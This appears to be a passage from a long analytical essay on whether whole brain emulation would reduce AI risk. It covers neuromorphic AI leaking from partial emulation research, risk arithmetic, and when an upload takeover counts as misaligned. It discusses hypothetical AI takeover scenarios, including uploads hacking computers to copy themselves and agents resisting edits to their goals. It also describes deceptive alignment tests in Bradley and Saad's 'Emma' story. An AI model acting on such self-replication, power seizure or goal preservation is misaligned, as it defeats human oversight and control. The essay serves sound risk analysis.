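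The poll and the workshop don't contradict each other. Someone can think the world would be safer if emulations came first and still not want to speed up work on them, because doing so might also make other AI arrive sooner without changing which comes first. When a commenter asked whether the argument also counted against accelerating de novo AI, someone familiar with the institute's work agreed that it did.

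### Is an early emulation era less dangerous?

The 10% risk in the calculation covers everything that might go wrong before the second transition. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the size of this risk probably depends on the order in which the research leading to emulation is done.

"Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" argues that emulation is generally safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson gave a similar reason in 1994 for not delaying uploads. This is compatible with the workshop's view that earlier superintelligence is worse, which concerns the AI that follows emulation. But the same delay could make the transition to emulations more dangerous and the later transition to AI less so.

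Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. If hospitals had stored ten thousand scans by the time somebody learned to run them, emulations of ten thousand different people could start at about the same time. Any one of them would find it harder to take over than a lone upload would.

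Computer security matters even more in their account. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processing time, but more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. An upload who can break into other people's computers can use them to run copies of herself, and the copies can break into more. If each one needs a week to steal enough hardware for one more, a single upload becomes about a million in 20 weeks. A government that saw this happening in a rival's data centres might act before it knew who was responsible.

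Security also determines whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expect that people can keep them secure, and recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

Their preference for slow processors is a problem for Salamon's argument, whose 4,000 years depend on fast ones. Suppose slow uploads would make the emulation transition only 5% risky but leave little time for safety work, so that the later AI transition would be 28% risky. The total risk is about 32%, slightly worse than the 30% risk of going directly to AI. Fast uploads might raise the first risk to 15% and cut the second to 15%, for a total of about 28%. If they raised the first risk to 20%, the total would be 32% again. Anyone who argues for emulation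 as a safety measure has to specify how fast the uploads would be and use the same speed to estimate both risks.

### Win, reprieve or added danger?

Hanson comes closest to calling early emulation a win, because he values the emulations' lives for their own sake. But he based his rating of 5 out of 10 for reaching the emulation stage on the chance of progressing beyond it.

Salamon thinks emulation would be a reprieve that probably improves the odds, though she is unsure whether anyone could make it come first. Bostrom also sees a reprieve, but he can't tell whether it would be worth going through two transitions. Shulman thinks emulation could be either a reprieve or an added danger, because the loyal copies who might enforce an agreement on AI could also override everyone else's values.

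Participants in the 2011 workshop thought that speeding up the development of emulation would probably increase the danger, but they did not judge the future that emulation might bring. Eckersley and Sandberg see emulation itself as a danger, though perhaps a modest one if it comes early and nobody can steal the computers.

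## Would trying to reach emulation first reduce the risk?

As of late 2026, trying to reach emulation first would probably not reduce the risk. A faithful upload might help humanity handle more advanced AI, but a project to build one would be much more likely to end with a partial understanding of the brain, which AI developers could use to build something that isn't a person. Emulation is also so far behind other AI that even a large effort would probably not change which comes first.

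### The worry about neuromorphic AI

According to one participant, everyone at the workshops after the 2011 Singularity Summit wished that faithful uploads could come before other general AI. But they couldn't see how to get such uploads before somebody used the same neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI, which would have neither a human upbringing nor human emotions.

Suppose neuroscientists discover how the brain learns so much from so few examples, but not how it produces guilt or affection. They still couldn't upload anyone, but an AI company could put the learning method into its next system straight away.

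In 2017, Eth compared three kinds of AI by how closely each resembles a brain. De novo AI resembles it least, and its designers have the best chance of giving it the values they choose. Neuromorphic AI is messier, so its values are harder to set, and it lacks the compassion that an upload, the closest to a brain, would inherit. Eth therefore expects safety to follow a J-curve as similarity to the brain increases, falling at first and then rising steeply as the copy becomes faithful. Eth follows Bostrom in ranking neuromorphic AI as the least safe.

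Eth still wants emulation to come first, but only if people can speed it up without making neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first. He suggests working on nanoscale neural probes, devices small enough to record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. Slicing a brain shows its structure but not its activity, so he thinks emulation will need such probes. Neuromorphic AI might not, because its builders need only general principles.

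Eth admits that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI. Suppose that without them neuromorphic AI would arrive in 2050, emulation in 2051 and de novo AI in 2065. If the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives first, in 2045. The probes would help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI only if it had been less than three years behind, and Eth expects a wider gap between the two because they depend on such different research.

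This argument is much weaker now that de novo AI is far ahead. Eth also treats the three kinds as separate competitors, but a company could combine two of them by adding a brain-like learning method to a language model. The result could be more capable than the original model and harder to understand.

### Why research would probably stop partway

Some critics of emulation research now argue that it does harm by default. They think a true emulation would be well worth its risks, since an emulated person who could think quickly and improve herself might stop anyone from building dangerous AI. But they expect research that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem to make matters worse, and they think partial success of this kind is far more likely than a true emulation.

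Those percentages are illustrative rather than measured. The idea is that the first results are too weak to matter, the last ones produce a person, and those in between mostly help people building other AI. A partial emulation could be something that doesn't talk or look human, such as a patch of simulated cortex that learns or a model of a single neuron that stays accurate for days.

Partial results are likely because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Researchers can reach its surface more easily than its depths, and can record electrical signals that last milliseconds more easily than changes in gene activity that take hours. A sudden jump from no data to a complete scan would leave no partial results to misuse, but such jumps are rare in science. An emulation could also do useful work before it was accurate enough to reproduce a person's kindness.

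Little knowledge has passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The critics say this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far, which is plausible but makes their argument hard to test. Still, there is demand for such knowledge. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has described collecting brain data to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

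The plan to rescue humanity with uploads normally assumes that human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, researchers will probably get part of that ability into a computer before they can upload a whole person, and those ideas could matter even though AI companies are already improving their systems quickly. Otherwise, the uploads would have little to add.

One could reply that uploads would add trustworthy motives rather than new abilities. If so, the leaked knowledge might matter less, but the project would have to copy the person's motives accurately, and these could be among the last things it gets right.

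### Filling the gaps with machine learning

A project that can't measure everything in a brain could train software to infer the rest. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, proposes recording both the structure and the activity of small animals' brains and training models to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Researchers would then apply those models to larger brains, where they can't record every cell. In 2021, Holler and colleagues showed that the size of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. This is encouraging, but strength is only one property, and the slower changes that make up learning are harder to predict.

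The safety argument gets weaker if engineers also train the emulation to perform well. Suppose an emulated accountant makes mistakes because the model of her memory is wrong. Engineers could adjust that model until her accounts balance. But many programs would balance the accounts, and very few of them work the way her memory did. She might seem like herself for thirty seconds but, over several months, learn in a way that no human does.

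People expect an upload to have human values because it is a copy of a person. That reason doesn't apply to any part that engineers train for performance instead of copying. It also wouldn't apply to a part they trained to imitate the person, because that isn't copying either.

Eth expects small errors to be tolerable because brains are resilient. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, suggests that this is true only of the brain's moment-to-moment signalling, which seems robust because people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules by which the brain changes itself are delicate, and poor sleep, antidepressants or one small genetic difference can alter memory or mood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisable but behave as if permanently drunk, or might be insane.

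Builders could leave learning out of an emulation, which would also avoid revealing how the brain learns. The emulated person would then behave plausibly for seconds or perhaps minutes and couldn't form new memories. Thousands of these short-lived copies could pass notes to each other, but language models can already work this way at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Could a project avoid the leak?

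A project could try to keep its work secret until it had a complete emulation, but it would probably need many specialists for many years, and some of them would leave for other jobs. Even a rumour that a method works can help a competitor.

Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it. This might work with a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer powerful enough to simulate them all. Real projects would have to simplify, so they would need to learn which details matter and test their answers on small pieces of brain. The tools they developed for copying a whole brain would also work on a useful part of it.

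Starting with flies and mice would let researchers check their methods before they risk emulating a human, and an emulated mouse is unlikely to be dangerous itself. But someone else could take its simulated cortex, make it a thousand times larger and train it on human text. Nobody knows whether that would work. If it did, a careful project that had emulated only flies and mice would have supplied the main component of a dangerous AI.

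### How small a leak is too much?

Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 30%, and that reaching emulation first would cut it to 20%. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, it reduces the expected risk by 5% of ten percentage points, or half a point. The other 95% of the time it fails. If failure adds *x* points to the risk, the attempt does more harm than good when

0.95*x* > 0.5

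so *x* only has to exceed about 0.53 points. A failed project that raised the risk from 30% to 31% would be bad enough.

The amount of risk that failure could add before the attempt stopped being worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of success. The limit is 2.5 points at a 20% chance of success, but only 0.1 at 1%. It also depends on how projects fail. In the original example, if half of the failures produced nothing usable, the others could each add about 1.05 points.

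Advocates of emulation therefore need either a good chance of finishing or a way to make failure nearly harmless.

### Mapping the wiring

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, could be a nearly harmless part of the work toward emulation, because a wiring map need not reveal how the brain learns.

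Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning system, which he thinks is fairly uniform across the cortex, from the Steering Subsystem, a tangle of perhaps a few thousand groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as hunger and loneliness. He thinks deciphering the learning system is dangerous because AI developers could use what is learned. Details of how the brain produces loneliness or compassion would be much less useful to them, but might help someone design an AI that cares about people.

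Laboratories now work out the role of about ten such groups a year, so if there are 3,000, the work will take 300 years at this rate. A wiring map wouldn't explain what each group does, but it could help researchers choose the important ones. Byrnes also thinks a map would add little to what smaller studies of the cortex have already measured about learning.

Critics reply that a complete map would include the cortex, and that publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build. They also doubt that knowing the source of human kindness would help much with an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Much of this disagreement is about whether people can delay advanced AI. Someone who expects a long delay will not want to risk shortening it by releasing even a little information that could speed up AI development. Those who expect AI to arrive regardless may accept that risk to learn something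 about motives.

This is a reasonable case for using connectomics to study human motives. It is a weaker case for trying to reach emulation first, because a map alone can't produce an upload, and Byrnes broadly agrees with the critics about projects that aim for one. He doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. He points out that even the fastest modern computers can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time, although a cheap machine can easily run a program that reproduces the game.

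### The 2023 uploading proposals

In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop chaired by Anders Sandberg on whether coordinated work could achieve emulation soon enough to matter. Many people had come to expect advanced AI sooner, which made the older, slower plans for emulation look useless. The participants compared timelines, considered which approaches they could accelerate, and discussed the risks. The institute also began to fund work in the area. It acknowledges the concern that emulation research might make AI more capable without making it safer, and says that earlier discussions had reached no consensus on this.

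David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, presented a plan there that he hoped could produce human uploads by about 2040. The uploads could then work on AI safety. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a debate about the plan with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organiser thought the plan would be enormously important if it worked, but found that few people knew about it. One technical question was whether the plan would be delayed by barcoding, which gives neurons distinguishable labels so researchers can trace them.

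One objection to the plan was that 2040 might be too late, because computers powerful enough to run an upload could already be running a more capable AI. Another was that nobody sensible would volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain. Supporters compared the volunteers to astronauts and suggested scanning people who were about to die anyway. But astronauts expect to come home. The project would also need volunteers who were good at AI safety research, and few people would be both willing and qualified.

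The disagreement about computing power also bears on the spill-over argument. Optimists point out that neurons may do simple calculations in a very roundabout way, so a program could do them directly with much less computing power. Even if they are right, deciding which calculations to keep requires the kind of understanding that AI companies want, and each simplification brings the program closer to neuromorphic AI.

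### Where emulation stands

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have known their wiring for nearly forty years, but nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which relies mainly on the 2025 report, calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole animal. The simulation reproduces the worm's basic movements but can't learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, still thinks starting with a small worm is the most promising route to emulating larger brains.

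Researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and early simulations of some of its circuits look promising. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. According to the essay, electron microscopes would need roughly 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain at current rates. A cheaper method, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see finer details, might need 16,000 machine-years if researchers can combine it with the fastest existing optics. Researchers would also need to know how the neurons behave. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation.

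Max Schons gives an optimistic estimate in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article released with the 2025 report. If researchers first succeed in emulating a brain of under a million neurons, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. Even then, he writes, it would probably be a generic brain that couldn't learn, not a copy of a specific person.

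Other AI has moved much faster. Language models already hold long conversations and write working software, and building them did not require mapping a brain. The essay predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even on Schons's dates, AGI would probably arrive before the first human emulation.

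Better AI would help with emulation too, for example by tracing neurons through millions of images. But tissue still takes time to prepare, and neurons take months to grow in a dish. The essay estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months after AGI arrived, and probably over a year.

### What remains of the plan

Without a pause in AI development, more capable AI would probably already exist when the first uploads arrived. The essay estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. A hundred uploaded safety researchers working around the clock would cost about $35 billion a year. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give them far less time to think than Salamon hoped.

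These estimates could be much too high if engineers learned to simplify the brain, but the same knowledge would help build other AI. A later speed-up also would not change the order in which the technologies arrive.

The plan makes more sense if governments agree to stop developing AI and keep the ban long enough for emulation to catch up. The essay estimates about a 1% chance that countries agree on such a moratorium and that emulations also turn out to be useful for safety. Investing $100 million before AGI might bring emulation forward by about nine days. This would help only if the moratorium collapsed during those nine days, when emulation would be ready with the investment but not without it. Combining these figures, the essay estimates that the investment would reduce existential risk by about three in a million.

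The essay also estimates that the same investment would bring other AI forward by about a day, which it treats as negligible. But if advancing AI by a year adds just 0.11 percentage points to existential risk, one day adds about three in a million, enough to cancel the investment's benefit. Many people who worry about AI would put the added risk from a year higher than that. The inputs are guesses, and the essay calls its calculation very stylised, so it can't show that the investment would do harm, but it does show that speeding up other AI by far too little to notice could outweigh such a small benefit.

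A moratorium would also make the leak more important. Companies that couldn't train larger models might look for better learning methods instead, and emulation researchers would be studying the best one known, the brain's. Some supporters think governments should fund emulation heavily once they have banned other AI. But unless the ban also controlled what happened to partial emulations, the funding could help people get around it.

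The critics accept that racing to finish would make sense if another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak and very little time to finish.

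## When does an emulation takeover count as misaligned AI?

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that the people affected by it would reject. Whether an emulation takeover counts as misaligned depends on whether an upload is an AI, whether other people could accept its aims, and whether biological humans keep any say over their future. Even an upload with excellent aims might rule the world forever and leave nobody else any say.

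### Is an upload an AI?

Several authors class emulations as AI by definition. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls a high-fidelity emulation a "digital intelligence", and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, treat emulations as AI systems that might need to be aligned. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* covers only what David Chalmers calls "non-human-based AI", which excludes self-improving AI based on the human mind, such as emulations. In this usage an emulation is still an AI, but a human-based one, so arguments about the goals of AI built from scratch may not apply to it.

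Usage isn't consistent even within one author's work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares emulations with AI as if they were rival technologies.

If uploads are AI, an upload who seizes the world has carried out an AI takeover, and estimates of the probability of AI takeover should include that case. But classifying uploads as AI doesn't show that this one was misaligned. If a vicious dictator uploads himself and conquers the world, his victims are no better off if he doesn't count as an AI.

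### Human values to begin with

The argument for calling a faithful emulation nearly aligned is that it is a human being. Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An AI built from scratch could lie far from both and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. An emulation would start near them, and would love some people, resent cheats and want a decent reputation without anyone programming it to. Even the critics who expect emulation research to do harm accept that a true emulation would be mostly aligned.

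However, "human values" can mean either the values of some particular human or values that most humans could live with. Bostrom's transcending upload is a catastrophe even if the copy is perfect, because the original person was selfish. Ordinary selfish people do limited damage because others can usually stop them.

Suppose one person in twenty would abuse absolute power. If a laboratory uploads one random volunteer and she takes over, there is a 5% chance that she becomes a tyrant, however good the scan. If it uploads a hundred volunteers, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is a potential tyrant, but about ninety-five would not abuse power and could restrain those who would. A group of uploads may therefore be safer than one.

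Hanson thinks people worry too much about values. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants neighbours who obey the law and sell things cheaply, and doesn't much care how they answer surveys about morality. Hanson would judge future machines the same way. This is sensible advice while the machines need the law to protect them from each other, but it gives little protection against an upload powerful enough to ignore the law or write a new one.

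### How an upload's values could drift

Bostrom says an emulation might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from and keep some of them even after enhancement. But he says these motives could easily become corrupted during the upload, when the emulation is later run, or through the enhancement itself.

An upload would have a reason to resist such changes. If a nurse wants her patients to live, she should refuse an edit that would stop her caring about them, because afterwards she would do less to keep them alive. Bostrom expects this reasoning to appeal to agents with almost any final goal. But he lists situations in which an agent might change its goals on purpose:

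- It may want others to trust it. An upload could make herself care about keeping promises for their own sake, and let a business partner inspect the change.
- Other people may have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It may have preferences about its own goals. A short-tempered upload might wish to become more compassionate.
- Some goals may cost more to store than they are worth. An upload who never meets an animal might delete her concern for them to save memory.

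Several of these changes could be good. Bostrom also remarks that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. An upload would start with the same attitude and much better tools for changing herself.

### Breeding cleverer uploads

Drift might be fastest if somebody tried to make uploads more intelligent without understanding how their brains work. Shulman suggested that groups of copies could improve themselves by trial and error. Some writers on AI risk argue that the same method could start an intelligence explosion:

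1. A researcher makes a thousand copies of an upload and changes the software of each one slightly, at random.
2. She tests them for general intelligence, keeps the best few and makes new copies from those.
3. She repeats this many times.
4. Since she selects only for intelligence, accidental changes in what the copies care about build up too.
5. At some point the copies are clever enough to improve themselves without much further damage to their values.
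6. The explosion then continues with whatever values they have left.

The outcome depends on how much drift happens before the fifth step. If each round preserved 99% of the upload's original values, twenty rounds would preserve 82% and two hundred would preserve 13%. Nobody can really measure values as a percentage, and the losses wouldn't be random, because a copy who stopped to ask whether it was right to delete the losers would finish fewer tests and so be more likely to be deleted.

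One precaution is to leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation has time to work out how to reduce drift in the next. Another is to stop early and ask the slightly cleverer copies to design a safe AI from scratch. Both fail if a competitor skips them. People who make this argument therefore tend to want heavy regulation of emulation, or a monopoly on it. A monopoly would remove careless competitors but make a single-upload takeover easier.

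The people involved might not be cautious. Early scans would probably destroy the brain and might not work, so the first volunteers would be unusually willing to take risks. Whoever ran the breeding programme would also have to tolerate the many mentally ill copies that Shulman expects such experiments to produce. People keen on uploading are currently more likely than most to worry about AI safety, which could partly offset this.

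Proponents of the argument still think uploads are probably a safer starting point than AI built from scratch. They expect such AI to produce either an excellent future or extinction, depending on whether its designers get the goals right. Partly corrupted human values would more often lead to something in between. They concede that outcomes worse than extinction would also be slightly more likely, because humans can be cruel.

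Critics have disputed several of the steps. Hanson doubts that random changes would achieve much, since brains are fragile and nearly every change would make them worse. The resilience of injured brains counts against this, but it may be a poor guide to the effects of software edits, because evolution prepared brains for injury and old age but not for such edits. A small tumour can change someone's character while leaving her able to reason. If edits work the same way, a breeding programme could raise intelligence quite easily while ruining the values that made uploads attractive.

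Another objection is that anyone who could breed cleverer uploads would already understand intelligence well enough to build AI without them. This is unconvincing, since farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

Testing might be a more serious obstacle. If finding out whether a copy is brilliant requires letting her spend ten years on a hard problem, fifty rounds would take five hundred subjective years. Uploaded supervisors running at the same speed would have those five hundred years to notice something going wrong.

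The claim about in-between outcomes is also disputed. One critic expects a badly modified upload to be worse than an indifferent machine, because it might still want people around, and still enjoy power or cruelty, after losing its compassion. A defender replies that losing a value is different from giving it less weight. Suppose an upload used to prefer music to gardening and now prefers gardening. With a galaxy's resources she can have almost as much as she wants of both, so the change hardly matters. The critic answers that nobody can fully satisfy both empathy and sadism, and the defender says most pairs of values don't conflict like that. This is true, but a change in the balance between empathy and sadism would matter more to everyone else than many changes in the balance between hobbies.

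The most optimistic reply is that a takeover by an upload is inherently safe. Even if she killed everybody else, one human would survive, and she would probably create simulated people for company. Her values might change, but older generations always think the young have terrible values. This comparison is weak because each human generation begins with roughly the same kind of brain as the last, which limits how strange its values can become. After enough rounds of random editing, it would be a stretch to call the winning upload human, and we would have no reason to expect her to want company.

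### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI tried to seize it. The paper defines alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want, and applies the term to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI.

They think these institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and less obviously because the institutions can't work without people. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers who will follow orders, so they can't ignore or mistreat everyone. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could end up in this position. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked while society as a whole moved further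 and further from what people wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, and regard even the milder one as an enormous loss of human potential. In relative disempowerment, the milder degree, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, energy or land because other users can pay more.

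Their argument is about AI in general, and they mention uploads only in a short summary of Hanson's book, so applying it to an emulation takeover is an extension. The extension is easy to make for biological humans. A clerk who loses her job to an upload is no better off than if she had lost it to a language model, and a government funded by taxes from uploads has little need of her either.

The extension is harder to make for humanity as a whole. An economy run by uploads would still depend on minds who have their own desires and can strike or refuse to shoot at a crowd, unless their employers have selected copies who never would. The dependence that now protects biological humans would protect uploads instead. Whether humanity would then have lost control depends on whether uploads are human, because if they are, influence would have passed from one group of humans to another. Kulveit and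 colleagues didn't have to decide this, because nobody was suggesting that the AI systems they had in mind were human.

Hanson hopes biological humans will keep some influence by owning capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Unlike the aristocrats, biological humans would also have rivals who think faster than they do.

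Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests faithfully and keep up with faster competitors. Even an upload of the person herself, which looks like the ideal delegate, might have little in common with her after one calendar year if it ran fast enough to keep up. Restarting the upload regularly from the same saved file would limit the drift, but each restart would erase years of the upload's life.

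*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose influence. This assumption may be doubtful if progress depends on healthy human societies to train scientists and pay for research. It would be easier to defend in an emulation economy, where uploads could do the research and buy the results.

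A test based on control also has a drawback, because an institution can do what humans want and still be cruel to anyone they don't count as human. Such an institution would be aligned in the sense Kulveit and colleagues use, but they say explicitly that they aren't judging whether the institutions they describe are ethical or just.

### When alignment wrongs the upload

Bradley and Saad describe what such cruelty might look like in a story where AI causes several disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more powerful models. By 2080 a company has turned to emulation and built Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. Her builders adjust the result by trial and error, which takes the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity before she can think coherently.

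They then align her by tricking her into believing that she has escaped, offering her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erasing her memory and altering her mind whenever she chooses badly. They make her afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, and subject her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. After about ten million subjective years, customers can start giving her tasks.

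Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: by creating her for this purpose, destroying copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice. They offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, and they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They conclude there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems until someone has answered these objections, but they don't recommend creating unaligned ones instead.

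The company has several possible defences, and Bradley and Saad find them all weak:

- It could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. But a man who punches a colleague has still wronged her, even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. Pleasure for later copies also does nothing for the ones already deleted.
- It could say that a less scrupulous competitor would treat emulations worse. If every company reasons like this, they create the race they were afraid of.
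- It could design Emma to welcome her treatment. Her builders can't do this from the start, though, because her values come from the very process that needs justifying. Her consent has the same problem.
- It could doubt that she is conscious. Bradley and Saad think even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to demand a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they live.

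A faithful upload of one willing adult would avoid part of this. She could agree to the tests before the scan, and her copy would remember agreeing. The copy would also start with a working mind, so nobody would have to put her through millions of years of confusion. But a safety test is much less informative if the copy can recognise it, so her examiners would still want to deceive her. She could also change her mind about the agreement on the first day. A more faithful copy would need less alignment, but aligning her would more clearly wrong her.

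Emma's story also shows that the values test doesn't specify whose values count. When she begins to think it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. The company would see the belief as a sign of misalignment, though most people would say she had noticed something true. If Emma and her copies rebelled only to stop this treatment, the company would certainly reject their aims. But the copies are also people affected by the outcome, and they would reject the company's aims.

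### The three cases

The table applies each test to the three reference cases.

| Reference case | By kind: has AI taken over? | By values: would others reject the uploads' aims? | By control: have biological humans lost their say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-upload takeover | Yes, if uploads are AI | Yes if the upload is selfish, even without drift | Yes |
| Subsistence emulation economy | AI dominates, but nobody seized power | Often not at first; more likely as editing and selection change the uploads | Yes; relative for owners of capital, absolute for people with nothing |
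| Shared emulation society | AI is the majority, but there is no takeover | No, as long as both groups keep roughly the values they have | Not in law; perhaps in practice |

A takeover by a single upload is the easiest case to classify, because a selfish upload fails every test. An upload who is kind and stays kind passes the values test, because she does what people want, but fails the control test, because people couldn't stop her if she didn't. Whether someone calls her aligned or misaligned depends on which of these two tests they are using.

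Whether the subsistence emulation economy counts as misaligned depends on whether one judges the individual uploads or the economy as a whole. A typical early upload might be a conscientious lawyer whose aims nobody would object to. Market selection among millions like her could still lead to a world that she and nearly everyone else would reject. This resembles the pattern Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which every part does its job while the whole system drifts away from what people want. Giving each upload good values wouldn't fix this unless those values included a willingness to limit competition, and enough other uploads shared it.

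The shared emulation society passes the values test, but the control test is harder to apply. The law gives biological humans a secure place there, while uploads pay most of the taxes and presumably staff most of the courts and police. If the uploads decided to change the law, humans would have little to bargain with and would depend on the uploads' friendship and principles, which value drift might erode.

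Biological humans could try to remove this danger by keeping a veto over the uploads or editing them to be loyal. The society would then do better on the control test, but the uploads would be closer to Emma's position. If uploads count among the people affected, a society that keeps human control by rewriting uploads' minds is also misaligned, and the humans are the misaligned party.

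## Why do different values give different verdicts?

People can agree on every fact about an emulation future and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. One may care about the total amount of good in the world, another about what happens to her own family, and a third about whether anything recognisably human survives.

A total utilitarian thinks the best future is the one with the most total welfare across everyone who ever lives, with bad lives counting as negative. It makes no difference who those people are. Someone with a person-affecting view thinks a future can only be good or bad by being good or bad for particular people, so creating an extra happy person benefits nobody. A humanist values the human species, its way of life or its history for its own sake, not just for its members' welfare.

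### Three futures in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A welfare of 0 means a life exactly as good as never existing, and 50 means a very good life. All three futures last equally long, and none can turn into another.

| Future | Population | Welfare per person | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion biological people | 50 | 500 billion |
| B | 10 trillion uploads | 1 | 10 trillion |
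| C | 10 trillion uploads | 50 | 500 trillion |

By total welfare, B is 20 times better than A but only 2% as good as C. A total utilitarian should prefer B to A, but can also call B an existential catastrophe because it permanently loses 98% of the value that the same number of uploads could have enjoyed. Hanson, who thinks hard-working uploads would have lives worth living, mostly compares B with A or with nothing. Calling B a flawed realisation requires comparing it with C. Some of the disagreement about emulation economies may therefore come from comparing them with different alternatives.

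By her values, A, the comfortable biological world, is a worse failure than B, achieving only 0.1% of what C does. So if she calls B a catastrophe, she has to call A one too.

Many people can't believe that B is better than A. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. However happy a population is, a total utilitarian must prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Judging futures by average welfare avoids this, since it makes A and C equally good and B far worse than both. But it also makes a universe containing one person with a welfare of 51 better than all three.

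It's also unclear how much value a future must lose before it counts as a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, argues against treating the future's value as all or nothing, partly because different groups may divide the resources. Suppose a tenth of the uploads in B belong to lineages that limit copying and live at 50, while the rest stay at 1. The total is then 59 trillion, about 12% of C and almost six times the original B. Asking only whether this future is a catastrophe would miss most of the value those lineages added.

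Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes the total utilitarian's case on a far larger scale. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Since a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be over ten trillion lives a second, about the number of uploads in B.

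Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because most people think present lives are usually worth living, and because a civilisation that could settle the supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. But it might not provide them. In a subsistence emulation economy, employers could easily make uploads happy but might earn more by not doing so. Even if Bostrom is right, the minimum conditions only guarantee something like B.

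### When lives are slightly bad

B is better than A only if the uploads' average welfare is above 0.05. If the average is −0.01, B's total welfare is −100 billion, which is worse than both A and an empty universe. Nobody could reliably tell a life at 0.05 from one at −0.01.

Even a difference of two points in welfare could be hard to settle. Suppose an upload works twelve hours a day, is never ill, and says she is glad to exist. One observer believes her and puts her welfare at 1. Another thinks she says this because her employer copies only people who do, and puts her welfare at −1. If all ten trillion uploads are like her, the first observer thinks B is 20 times better than A, while the second thinks B is one of the worst things that could happen.

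A small risk of misery can also outweigh a large chance of modest contentment. If there is a 90% chance that each upload has a welfare of 1 and a 10% chance that each has a welfare of −10, the expected welfare per upload is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and B's expected total is −1 trillion. A total utilitarian would choose A, although B would most likely turn out better.

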